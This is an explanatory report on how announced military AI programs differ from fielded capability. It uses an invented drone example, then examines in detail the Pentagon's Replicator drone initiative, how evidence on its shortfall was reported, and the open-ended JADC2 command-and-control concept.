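# Gaps between announced and fielded military AI programs

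## From announcement to usable capability: the stages and the evidence for each

Armed forces often announce artificial intelligence (AI) programs years before any unit can use them. An official names a number of drones, a date, or an effect such as faster targeting. Budgeting, buying, testing and training follow, and may produce the promised system, a smaller or later version, or nothing. Announced capability is what officials have publicly said a force has or will have by a given date. Fielded capability is the part held by units that have the training, supplies, networks and orders to use it. Commanders who confuse the two may plan around weapons they do not have, and analysts who confuse them will misjudge a rival.

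Much of the public evidence on such gaps comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), and three of its programs recur throughout. Replicator, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for sharing data across all its forces so that commanders in any service can direct them using the same information. Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment with a few operators. It has become a major program that searches satellite imagery and other data for potential targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon May Be Slow to Paradigm Shift in AI-Driven Weapons*.

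### Why the target comes first

Officials have reasons to announce a target before they know how they will meet it. Hicks and Sherman (2026) describe these reasons as insiders in *Move Fast and Scale*. Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, and Aaron Sherman wrote her speeches. They announced the initiative before anyone had selected the systems. They expected a public goal and timetable to help deter China, and they thought a call to arms was vital to galvanize industry, Congress and the Pentagon's own bureaucracy. Hicks also saw the five-year plan starting in fiscal year 2025 as her administration's last major chance to put autonomy into the budget, and Congress had to see progress before then to consider the investment a good risk. A public promise was also hard to take back, which left opponents inside the department less room to dilute or delay the initiative.

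An early target is good evidence of what leaders want but not of what units will get. It can still be sincere. Hicks's team, by its own account, checked beforehand whether enough suitable systems were already in the budget and judged the goal ambitious but feasible.

### The stages, in one invented program

Suppose a deputy defense minister tells a trade conference that the army will field 3,000 small reconnaissance drones within 24 months. Each drone will pick out vehicles in its own video and keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link. The table tracks this promise through the day of the deadline. The program, called Sandpiper, and the numbers in the table are invented.

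| Stage | Drones | What reduced the number |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 3,000 | |
| Budget request | 2,200 | Each drone cost more than the speech assumed |
| Contract | 1,900 | The legislature passed the budget five months late and trimmed it |
| Prototype trials | 1,250 | One of two designs failed, and the army cancelled its order for 650 |
| Delivery | 900 | A motor supplier fell behind |
| Fielding | 340 | Few brigades had trained operators, spare batteries and cleared radio frequencies |
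| Proven use | 60 | One battalion flew the drones on operations, under jamming, and recorded the results |

The minister can truthfully claim to have requested money for 2,200 drones, ordered 1,900 and received 900. Units can use 340, about 11 percent of the number promised. Evidence that the drones do what the speech described exists for only 60. Real programs do not always follow this order, since a force may contract for prototypes first and production later, or buy a drone already on the market and skip most of the trials.

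A budget request is a proposal, and the legislature decides what to appropriate. When the US Congress misses its deadline, the Pentagon runs on a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each budget line at its existing amount. Hicks and Sherman count a total of nearly five years under such resolutions since 2011. To start something new between budgets, officials can "reprogram" money, or move it from one purpose to another, but Congress must approve transfers above a set threshold. A program of record is more secure because it has formal approval and its own line in the defense budget.

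People in the defense industry call the gap between stages, where projects are lost, the valley of death. Officials who mapped the Pentagon's innovation process for Hicks found several such gaps: between basic research and advanced development, between prototype and program of record, and between an established program and production at a useful scale. Some projects should fail, since trials exist to weed out bad ideas. The Pentagon's Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve tried out new systems in joint field experiments. It judged nine of its first 23 projects mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production, so counting all 23 as coming capability would have been wrong for 14 of them.

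One faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition," lets a program build a prototype or field proven technology within five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that 18 of the 40 costly programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. The Navy finished one such effort, for an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile, earlier than planned but had no capability to deliver.

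Delivery means that the maker has handed a system over and the military has accepted it, whether or not any unit can use it yet. The Pentagon's nearest formal equivalent to fielding is initial operational capability. By GAO's definition, this typically means that some units have received the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programs that had reached this milestone took 11 years on average from program start. These programs are among the most expensive things the Pentagon buys, and a small drone should take far less time, but the average helps explain why a two-year promise startled people familiar with Pentagon acquisition. A program can declare the milestone before the required assets are available. The Air Force's KC-46A tanker program declared it in October 2024, and GAO noted in July 2026 that the program still did not have those assets available. Software programs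 may instead declare a minimum viable capability, which is the smallest working version people can use, with updates to follow. That declaration doesn't show how much of the original plan the first version covers.

### Five kinds of gap, and one in reverse

Sandpiper has a quantity gap because the army promised 3,000 usable drones and has 340. If the remaining 2,660 arrive three years late, the quantity gap will close but a schedule gap will remain. Schedule gaps often exist before officials acknowledge them. GAO found that two major programs had officially delayed initial operational capability by more than a year. Eight more had delayed the tests and production decisions on which that milestone depends, so they are probably late already, whatever their official dates.

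A performance gap opens when the systems arrive but do less than officials promised. Sandpiper would have one if its drones lost their links under jamming. A scope gap opens when officials redefine the goal. The army might start counting training quadcopters toward the 3,000, or quietly drop the jamming requirement. Such changes can be sensible. GAO urges the Pentagon to let requirements evolve as developers learn what works, and a program run that way will rarely end with the goals it first announced. An outsider can allow for this by scoring the program against both the original goal and the current one.

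The remaining kind is a use gap, where the system exists but units cannot or do not use it. Kelley Sayler's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, asks how many people it would take to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, and what other work those people would be taken from. Even a unit that uses its drones may not yet use them well. In *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a Brookings panel transcript, T. S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first phase, described an Army brigade that had no modern drones until the program supplied some. In exercises, the commander found them among the brigade's most lethal weapons, but the brigade staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing.

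A program manager under pressure to meet a date may deliver fewer or weaker systems and report success on schedule, so avoiding a delay can create a shortfall in quantity or capability.

A force can also have more than outsiders believe, because governments keep some systems secret. GAO's annual review leaves out classified programs, which account for a substantial part of the services' spending. Hicks and Sherman write that Congress and the Pentagon agreed to acknowledge a smaller sum for Replicator in 2024 than the real one, because naming the budget lines would have revealed which kinds of system they were buying first. Outsiders can also underestimate systems that aren't secret. Where developers update software every few weeks, a year-old test report describes a version that nobody runs any more, and the current one is usually better. The number of systems that an outsider can prove from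 public records is best read as a minimum.

### Turning an announcement into a checkable claim

Testing an announcement requires a record of six things: the unit counted, the quantity, the date, the place, the operating conditions and the speaker's exact verb. The Sandpiper speech gives a unit (small reconnaissance drones), a quantity (3,000), a date, a condition (jamming) and a verb (field). It gives no place, which matters because drones in a depot at home do little for a garrison overseas. The record should list the place as "not stated", because even a reasonable guess would create a test that the speaker never accepted.

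Real announcements tend to omit more details. An official news story from December 2024, Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*, describes Replicator as "focused on fielding thousands" of attritable platforms, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat, across multiple domains by August 2025. The date is firm, and "fielding" is a strong verb. But "thousands" is not an exact number, a platform could be a hand-launched quadcopter or a boat, and the sentence includes no place or conditions.

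Long programs need intermediate dates as well. The US Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with a new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control, by the end of fiscal year 2032. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army has no schedule showing which units will receive it in each year after 2027. Without one, nobody can show that the program is behind until very late. Counts of "fielded" divisions also need care, because they could include divisions with different equipment. The Army planned to give its 4th Infantry Division the whole system, while the 25th received new software running on an earlier set of hardware.

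In a claim about a program's progress, the verb matters most. "Selected" and "put on contract" describe decisions and paperwork, and "delivered" describes a handover. Only "fielded" means the capability is usable, and people use the word loosely. On August 21, 2025, days before Replicator's deadline, Allen told the Brookings audience that the team had delivered "hundreds" of drones by the time he left, a couple of months earlier, and had put thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service reported this as a former official's observation that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the summer of 2025. *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025), published by the regional news site WTMA, then said that a Congressional Research Service review had "found" this. In the retelling, "delivered" became "fielded", a figure from about June became a figure for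 the August deadline, and the thousands on contract were left out. The number may still be roughly right, but Allen is its only source.

### What each source can prove

A speech is good evidence of the goal, the date and the words used, but it omits whatever the speaker prefers to withhold, which was a great deal in Replicator's case. DefenseScoop (2025) described the Pentagon as secretive about the initiative from the start and reported that members of Congress had complained of trouble getting information. Hicks and Sherman confirm that the Pentagon withheld information deliberately. Official news can also lag behind events. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and the Pentagon named only some of them in May 2024.

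Budget books show what a government has asked to spend, and on which lines, but not what arrived. Dividing the money by the price of a unit can badly mislead. For fiscal year 2026, GAO traced about $3.3 billion in requests for the Army's new network. Army officials told GAO that only a portion was for the 4th Infantry Division, and that most would go to the first year of replacing older equipment and to fielding in 2027. They put the cost of equipping one division at over $1 billion, so dividing the request by that figure would misleadingly suggest that it would equip three divisions.

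A contract notice identifies the buyer, the seller, the purpose and usually a maximum value. Palantir is the main builder of the software that grew out of Project Maven, and The Cipher Brief reported that the Pentagon's five-year, $480 million award to the company was meant to extend the software to tens of thousands of users. The award shows that the Pentagon intended to pay and how many users it had in mind, but not whether those people use the software or whether it improves their decisions. Terms also vary. The Army used "other transaction" agreements for its network prototypes, which are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules.

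Manufacturers know best what has left the factory, and their specifications show what a system can do in conditions they chose. They also want to impress customers and investors. Hicks and Sherman recall that many of the start-ups supplying Replicator wanted to publicize their role, but the Pentagon withheld confirmation until it had reviewed their cybersecurity, so a manufacturer's silence is weak evidence that it has no order.

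GAO's auditors are the best general source on cost and schedule because they can read internal documents, question officials and compare a program with its own earlier estimates. But much of their information comes from the program offices under review, some of it through questionnaires. Their annual assessment focuses on the most expensive programs, so it omits many cheap drones and small software projects. The work is also slow. The July 2026 edition took 15 months and relied partly on cost reports from December 2023.

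An inspector general, who investigates from inside a department, can examine whether a program serves the need that justified it. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2024) set out to assess how effectively the military services and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, had chosen systems to meet the needs of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) still listed the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026, five months after Replicator's deadline. CRS papers are useful guides to the public record and to the questions Congress is asking, but their figures are only as reliable as the sources they cite, so those sources are worth checking.

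The best evidence of performance comes from operational tests, in which troops use a system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), publishes a yearly summary of its work, most recently in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025, according to a June 2026 review by GAO, and staff cuts that year reduced its capacity to monitor them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing the same review, reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, the fast route that a new AI system might well take. The lack of a bad test report may therefore only mean that nobody independent tested the system. GAO's auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented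 shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Some capabilities are hard to test. DOT&E acknowledges gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range, networked kill chains, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it. Favorable results also come with conditions that a summary can easily omit. After an exercise in early 2026, Army evaluators called the new network's communications links resilient and effective, but noted that the exercise had not stressed them to full capacity.

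Battlefield reports are the only evidence of how a system performs against an enemy trying to defeat it. Many come from combatants and manufacturers, who would rather publicize hits than misses, and a video of one strike doesn't show how many drones failed to arrive. Combat use also doesn't mean that a system is available in large numbers. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Brookings audience that the Switchblade, a small drone that circles and then dives onto its target, was already flying in Ukraine before Replicator took it up. As far as she could remember, production at that point was still in single digits.

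## Checking a numerical target: the Replicator drone initiative

Replicator is easier to check than most military AI programs because its announcement gave a quantity and a deadline, and promised to field the systems. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks said that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains". Greenwalt (2023) quoted this pledge to Congress that October in *DOD's Replicator Program*. Hicks argued that US forces still benefited from weapons that are large, expensive and few, but had been too slow to adopt ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Breaking Defense, 2023). She admitted that the goal was "easier said than done", according to The War Zone's *Replicator is DoD's big play to build thousands of autonomous weapons* (2023).

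### Turning the pledge into a test

| Element | What Hicks said | How an outsider can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attritable autonomous systems | Uncrewed craft that are cheap enough to lose and do some tasks without a human steering |
| Quantity | "Multiple thousands" | At least 2,000 |
| Spread | "Multiple domains" | At least two of air, land, sea surface, underwater and space |
| Date | 18 to 24 months | February 28 to August 28, 2025 |
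| Place | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conditions | Should work when communications are poor or cut off | Needs test or combat results |
| Verb | "Field" | Units can use the systems, not merely store them |

The Pentagon had a more exact number in mind than "multiple thousands" but classified it. Some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they never learned the number. Outsiders can check only whether the program reached the minimum implied by the public target, which can't sensibly be lower than 2,000 drones. The classified target may be higher, so the program could have reached 2,000 and still fallen short.

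The pledge also defined the unit being counted loosely and set no price limit. Hicks and Sherman recall that when Pentagon leaders first met to plan the initiative, one service wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't conflict with its other modernization priorities. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the price of one Replicator weapon, the Switchblade 600, at well over $100,000. Ukrainian drones for the same purpose can cost as little as $300.

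The pledge's lack of a location matters because Replicator was meant to counter China. Around May 2025, the Army brigade commander whom T. S. Allen described to the Brookings audience showed the defense secretary some Replicator drones in Poland. Those drones count toward the pledge, but they add nothing to US strength in the western Pacific while they are in Europe.

Hicks narrowed the date in August 2024, when she told an industry conference that the goal meant "by the end of August 2025", according to MeriTalk. August 31, 2025 is therefore a fair deadline.

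### The money and the systems

The Congressional Research Service lists three sums: a request to reprogram $300 million from fiscal year 2023, $200 million that Congress appropriated for 2024, and a $500 million request for 2025. These add up to the $1 billion over two years that Hicks announced in March 2024, but the first two may overlap. According to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators cancelled the budget lines that the Pentagon had offered to draw from and put that money into the 2024 defense act, without waiting for all four committees to review the reprogramming request.

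The money also came late. Congress passed the 2024 act six months into the fiscal year and never passed a regular defense budget for 2025. The president signed the law containing the $500 million that filled the gap on July 4, 2025, eight weeks before the deadline. The $1 billion is not the whole cost, because Hicks required the services and other sponsors to fund most of the second group of systems themselves, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which coordinated Replicator, added some money from its own budget.

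The total still allows a rough check. A billion dollars spread over 2,000 systems comes to $500,000 each, several times the cost of a small drone, even a Switchblade. By this estimate, the budget could have covered the minimum number and left a good deal for software and testing. It was less clear whether the money and the factories would be ready in time.

Officials have confirmed four systems by name. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 are loitering munitions, which are drones that attack by diving into their targets. Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100 are small reconnaissance drones. The press has also reported that the program includes an underwater vehicle, Anduril's Dive-LD, and a drone that intercepts other drones, Fortem's DroneHunter F700. The Pentagon also hired seven companies to write software for autonomy and for command and control.

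All four confirmed systems fly, so they can't show by themselves that Replicator reached "multiple domains". To conclude that it did, an outsider must rely on the Pentagon's statement that it also chose uncrewed boats, which it did not name, and on Allen's description of work with the Navy. The named systems are certainly not the full set. By late 2024, more than 30 companies had won Replicator contracts, out of more than 500 the Pentagon considered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*.

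### Two years of "on track"

Deliveries began in May 2024. Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says* noted that Hicks did not specify which systems had arrived or where they had gone. In August 2024 she said Replicator was "on track". In December, DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, said it was "in good shape" to provide multiple thousands of systems within eight months. In January 2025, ten days before she left office, Hicks repeated that the program was on track to meet its goal.

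Each of these statements is a forecast. None gives the number of systems units had, the number the plan called for by that date, or the rate at which factories were producing them. Those three figures would have let readers judge the forecasts. In their absence, "on track" meant only that the people in charge still expected to succeed.

Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, made a more carefully worded claim in *FY26 Written Posture Statement* (2025). He told senators on June 18 that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, with "thousands more planned" in the next budget. This wording does not establish that the first thousands had arrived, and Allen, who left the program that same month, put deliveries by then in the hundreds.

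Allen nevertheless called the result "sort of mission accomplished". He counted the hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract that were still coming off the assembly line. Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* that Allen said the goal was on track when he left. His claim is reasonable if the goal was to get thousands of drones into production, but the pledge was to field them.

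After the deadline, officials again changed how they described Replicator. In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, an unnamed defense official said the administration was ensuring the "successful transition" of proven capabilities to their users, but declined to discuss status or cost. At a conference around the same time, Sarah Pearson, a DIU director, called Replicator a "prototype effort" that the unit was handing to the services. Producing prototypes is a much smaller commitment than fielding thousands of systems, so judging Replicator as a prototype effort means holding it to an easier test than its original target.

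### What "hundreds" proves

The figure most often quoted for Replicator's result, "hundreds", comes from Allen's remark at Brookings about the period before he left. WTMA and others credited it to the Congressional Research Service, which had cited only one former official. Responsible Statecraft wrote that the service "points out" that only hundreds had materialized by the target date, and The Washington Times cited the service as indicating that the Pentagon had missed its goal. DefenseScoop referred to "several current and former defense officials" but quoted only Allen giving a quantity.

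His remark is still good evidence for June. He had run the program, he had no obvious reason to understate its results, and he said that the drones had gone to the operating force and not just to an exercise. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 and the minimum target is 2,000, Replicator had delivered 10 to 45 percent of that minimum when he left. Against a target of 3,000, it had delivered 7 to 30 percent. These ranges are illustrative because both ends of "hundreds" are guesses and the real target is secret. They also count deliveries, so the share that units could use may have been lower.

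The remark can't show what happened between June and the end of August, but arithmetic suggests how much faster deliveries would have had to become. They had been under way for about 56 weeks when Allen left, and about 11 weeks remained. If 900 had been delivered by then, the average had been 16 a week, and reaching 2,000 would have required 100 a week, roughly a sixfold increase. If only 200 had been delivered, it would have required 164 a week, about 46 times the earlier average. A new production line might manage a sixfold increase as it reaches full speed, but a 46-fold increase is very hard to believe.

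Some of the evidence that Replicator missed its target doesn't depend on Allen. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the program had missed its August target. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people, including current and former officials and executives who had worked with the program, and several gave reasons for a production lag. But *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, noted that as of August, DIU was still reporting that it was on track. Hicks and Sherman say they don't know whether the program met the deadline, and that it may have reached the target number since.

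Replicator therefore very probably did not meet its public target by the date Hicks set. The size of the shortfall is unknown. If the thousands of systems on contract arrived during 2026, the program may have reached its target quantity some months late.

### Why deliveries lagged

According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them. Others proved unreliable, or were too expensive or too slow to build for the Pentagon to buy in quantity. The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags* adds that some of the Journal's sources blamed the military for pushing systems that weren't ready.

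Kumar's description of the strategy supports much of this. She told the Brookings audience that Replicator combined systems already in the pipeline with bets on new ones that might not work. The bets used up resources, and she accepted that a new firm still expanding its factory might not produce hundreds or thousands of systems in two years. She said the bets were meant to give new manufacturers a start. That may have been wise industrial policy, but it made a two-year target harder to hit. Hicks and Sherman's own model of a successful crash program was the rush to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan, which government auditors said succeeded partly because it used only proven technologies.

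Software was a separate problem, because a commander with drones from five manufacturers may have five control stations and no way to give the whole group one task. The Journal reported that the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Kumar said that the task becomes much harder at around 30 systems. She also said that the team had thought first about hardware in 2023, and that she wished she had turned to software earlier. Allen's group then spent about six months collecting test and operational data from across the Pentagon before developers could make full use of it. The second group of systems, which emphasized this software, became public only in November 2024, nine months before the deadline.

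Trials in mid-2025 suggest that the problem was still unsolved. Responsible Statecraft describes a software fault that caused autonomous boats to collide off California. DIU then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator. This evidence concerns performance more than quantity. Two thousand drones that each need a separate pilot would meet the pledged number without giving commanders the coordinated mass that Hicks described.

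People close to the program offered The Washington Times several other explanations. Some in industry said the buying system couldn't get from contract to fielding in two years whatever DIU did, much as Greenwalt had warned Congress in 2023. Others blamed DIU for favoring newcomers that had only prototypes to offer. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took over, and another said DIU had to buy drones itself because the services were buying fewer. Hicks and Sherman point to wind and wildfires in southern California, which interrupted production at AeroVironment, though they note the company was only one of several suppliers.

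Most of these people were explaining a failure that somebody else had caused, so none of them is a neutral judge. The explanation that the systems were immature and the software was late is the best supported, because Kumar, who had helped run the program, described much the same difficulties while defending it. The late budgets are also on the public record, but nobody has shown how many drones they delayed.

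### Range, weather and a classified evaluation

A full count of the drones would not show whether they were the right ones. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator's systems can fly far enough to be useful in the Indo-Pacific, and whether they can work in the bad weather of the places where US forces might fight. The question of range applies most to small battery-powered drones. Allen said that for some systems the battery determines how long they can stay over a target and how long they can sit charged before launch. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into what he calls a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet. But the Brookings moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, recalled that Paparo had also cautioned against treating short-range drones as the answer to everything in a theater thousands of miles across.

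The second group of systems included the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a partial remedy meant to lead to cheaper long-range strike weapons. Allen called it more of a developmental effort, so it probably added little to the count by August 2025.

The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) assessed whether the first group of systems could meet the operational needs of Indo-Pacific Command. The office issued the report on September 2, 2025, two days after Replicator's deadline, but classified all of it and released no redacted version. The Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing in January 2026, four months after it was issued.

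The most relevant independent evidence on Replicator is entirely classified, so officials who cite the program's success can't point to it. The classification doesn't imply a bad result, because assessing the program properly would mean comparing particular weapons with particular war plans, and a government would keep that secret whether the result was good or bad. The classified evidence is the best starting point for a reader with a security clearance, but it doesn't cover the second group of systems, which includes most of the coordinating software.

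### The successor offices

Replicator's drone work, usually called Replicator 1, moved in 2025 from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization within US Special Operations Command. Responsible Statecraft reported that the group had two years to carry out the initiative's goals, a new period that began as the original two years ran out. People who had worked on the program disagreed about the move, according to The Washington Times. Some feared that the other services would lose access to a program meant for all of them. Others thought that special operations forces were good at developing new equipment quickly, or said that Replicator had always been due to leave DIU.

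In December 2025 Paparo said the initiative was alive, and he and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described work on larger attack drones with longer range, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). This work may be a response to the complaint that the first drones purchased had too little range, or the plan may always have been to move from small drones to larger ones. Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a hearing that the group would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). The smallest attack drones belong to a separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program.

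Replicator 2, which the Pentagon announced in September 2024, is instead meant to defend against small drones. Then-Secretary Lloyd Austin directed it at threats to "our most critical installations and force concentrations". That goal is harder for outsiders to check than a target number of drones, because they would need to know which sites mattered and what each could shoot down before and after the program. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which now leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

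These moves complicate any later count. If the new group announces thousands of drones, some will be systems that Hicks's team ordered, and others will come from new money and new designs. Only the drones her team ordered help settle whether the 2023 pledge was late or failed. Counting the LUCAS also requires care. US forces first used this copy of an Iranian attack drone in combat in early 2026. It is cheap and expendable, as Replicator's systems were meant to be, but it is not among the systems the Pentagon has named for the initiative.

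### Was faster buying the real goal?

Replicator's defenders say that the drones were only half of the purpose, and that the initiative was also meant to prove a faster way of buying that the Pentagon could repeat for other needs. This argument predates the deadline. Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, described Replicator as "first and foremost about transforming internal processes" in the unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), published three months after the launch. In the charter issued on launch day, Hicks told senior leaders to take on one military problem at a time, in 18-month sprints, and to identify the barriers that each one exposed.

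Normally one office confirms that commanders need a system, a second checks the first, and a third looks for money, which Hicks and Sherman estimate can take one to two years. Replicator put those officials on the same secure call to decide together, while others were already checking factories and contracts. Hicks approved the first systems less than four months after the launch. The services still ran most of the purchases so that their own staff would learn the new process. Kumar said that a concrete product made reform manageable. Earlier efforts had tried to fix every barrier at once, but her team only had to fix those that kept it from delivering thousands of drones.

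Defenders can also point to lasting products. The team set up a way for small firms to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity standards and a process for deciding early what to keep secret about a new system. It gave many companies their first military contract. Allen said the Navy, with Replicator's help, was on course to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. Congress then provided far more money. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability Replicator had begun. That estimate rests on their own reading of budget lines, and the Pentagon is unlikely to confirm it.

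This argument is serious, but it doesn't make the number irrelevant. Hicks chose the target so that success would convince skeptics, and Beck said in DSIAC's *Defense Officials Report Progress on Replicator Initiative* that the goal was to deliver the capability "and also build the new muscle". Delivering the drones was the test of the process. Missing the target does not prove that the process failed, because a process can be much faster than the old one and still too slow for an extreme deadline. But it does mean that defenders need other evidence that the process works.

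The Pentagon will have replicated the process when different people use it to field a different product faster than usual, without close attention from the leaders who invented it. Replicator's first deliveries came about nine months after its launch, which is quick by Pentagon standards, but the first group of systems included the Switchblade, which predated the initiative. The time from selection to fielding for systems that were new in 2023 would be a stronger test of speed, but the Pentagon has kept most of Replicator's systems secret.

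Replicator 2 is the closest thing to a repeat of Replicator 1, and judging by the public dates, it moved more slowly. Its first announced purchase came more than 15 months after the program was announced, while Replicator 1 had delivered drones to units after nine. The comparison is rough because counter-drone defenses are a different kind of product and a new administration reorganized the work halfway through. But a repeatable method would also have to work under new leadership.

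Kumar and Allen acknowledged this weakness when asked whether the Pentagon could run 50 Replicators at once. Both said the limit was senior leaders' attention, and Allen added that the program's managers had been unusually talented. He expected the services to run perhaps five or six similar efforts on their own. Some evidence supports him. When Hicks told sponsors to pay for their own systems in the second group, they kept nominating systems and found the money. But The Washington Times reported that the steering groups behind Replicator appeared to have been sidelined, and the former official's account of falling purchases by the services is also evidence against adoption.

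Later reforms are hard to credit to Replicator in particular. In November 2025 Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's slow system for approving requirements, and Beck welcomed the wider overhaul as a sign that he took the same transformation seriously. But the war in Ukraine was also pushing armed forces toward cheap drones, and at the March 2026 hearing Owen West, Hegseth's adviser on small drones, credited the president's executive order and a directive from Hegseth. Wicker, who had wanted to expand Replicator tenfold in 2025, said at the same hearing that the American drone industry was "essentially starting from near zero".

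The services' budgets are a better test than any of these tributes of whether Replicator's method has lasted beyond the officials who started it. Defense Daily's *Hicks* (2024) noted that industry was waiting for the services to request programs of record for Replicator systems in the fiscal 2026 budget. The method has lasted if a service pays for such a system from its own budget year after year and fields the next one faster than it used to. A large one-time sum from Congress shows only that Washington now wants drones, since the Pentagon can spend it through the old process as easily as the new one.

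## Checking a goal with no defined end: Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Pentagon has pursued JADC2 since 2019 and asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025 alone, but it has never publicly set a target number or a deadline, as Hicks did for Replicator. Officials describe JADC2 as a concept to guide what the services build and buy, and say it has no single end state. Nobody can therefore check whether the Pentagon has finished it. Outsiders can only check whether particular commands can now do things they couldn't do before.

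### The swivel chair

The Pentagon runs much of its command and control from large operations centers. Analysts there collect and assess data from many systems on many screens, then type it by hand into another system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the fullest public audit of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, calls this the "swivel chair" approach. Analysts still retype data partly because the systems hold it in different formats and at different classification levels.

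Suppose a surveillance aircraft finds an enemy ship. If the aircraft's report arrives on one network and the list of available missiles is on another, an analyst has to copy the ship's position across while the ship keeps moving. The separate networks also keep AI from doing this work, because the software can't reach all the data it would need to sort through.

The services created the problem by building their networks separately. Army networks could not exchange data with Navy or Air Force ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) reported that even two Air Force fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, could not share information, in part because each came with its own communications system. Commanders were also planning air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, while officials argued that a future war might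 leave only hours, minutes or even seconds to decide.

### From every sensor to 12 functions

In 2019 the Pentagon promised to connect "every sensor to every shooter". A sensor could be a satellite or a ship's radar, and a shooter could be any unit or weapon able to act on what the sensor found. Officials compared JADC2 to Uber, because it would match a target with the best-placed weapon as Uber's software matches a rider with the best-placed driver. Officials were still making the promise in 2022, when *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022) described a system to connect "any sensor to any shooter in any domain".

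Taken literally, connecting every sensor to every weapon was a goal an outsider could check, but a poor one. A force with 1,000 sensors and 1,000 weapons has a million possible pairings, and most would never be useful. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

The Pentagon's strategy replaced the promise with a broader goal. The Department of Defense's eight-page *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) describes an ability to "sense, make sense, and act" faster than an enemy. It sets out five lines of effort: data, people, technology, links with nuclear command and control, and information sharing with partners. It also describes JADC2 as an approach that goes beyond any single system. C4ISRNet (2022) noted that the Pentagon released the summary almost a year after the defense secretary approved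 the full strategy. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022) criticized the summary for giving little insight into how the services would make the idea work. In January 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon still hadn't settled which existing systems would contribute.

Later that year officials changed the name to CJADC2, adding a "C" for "combined" to show that US forces would share data with allies. Margaret Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said they wanted to "send out the signal" that the United States fights alongside its allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). The change made the goal harder to reach, because success now depended partly on other governments.

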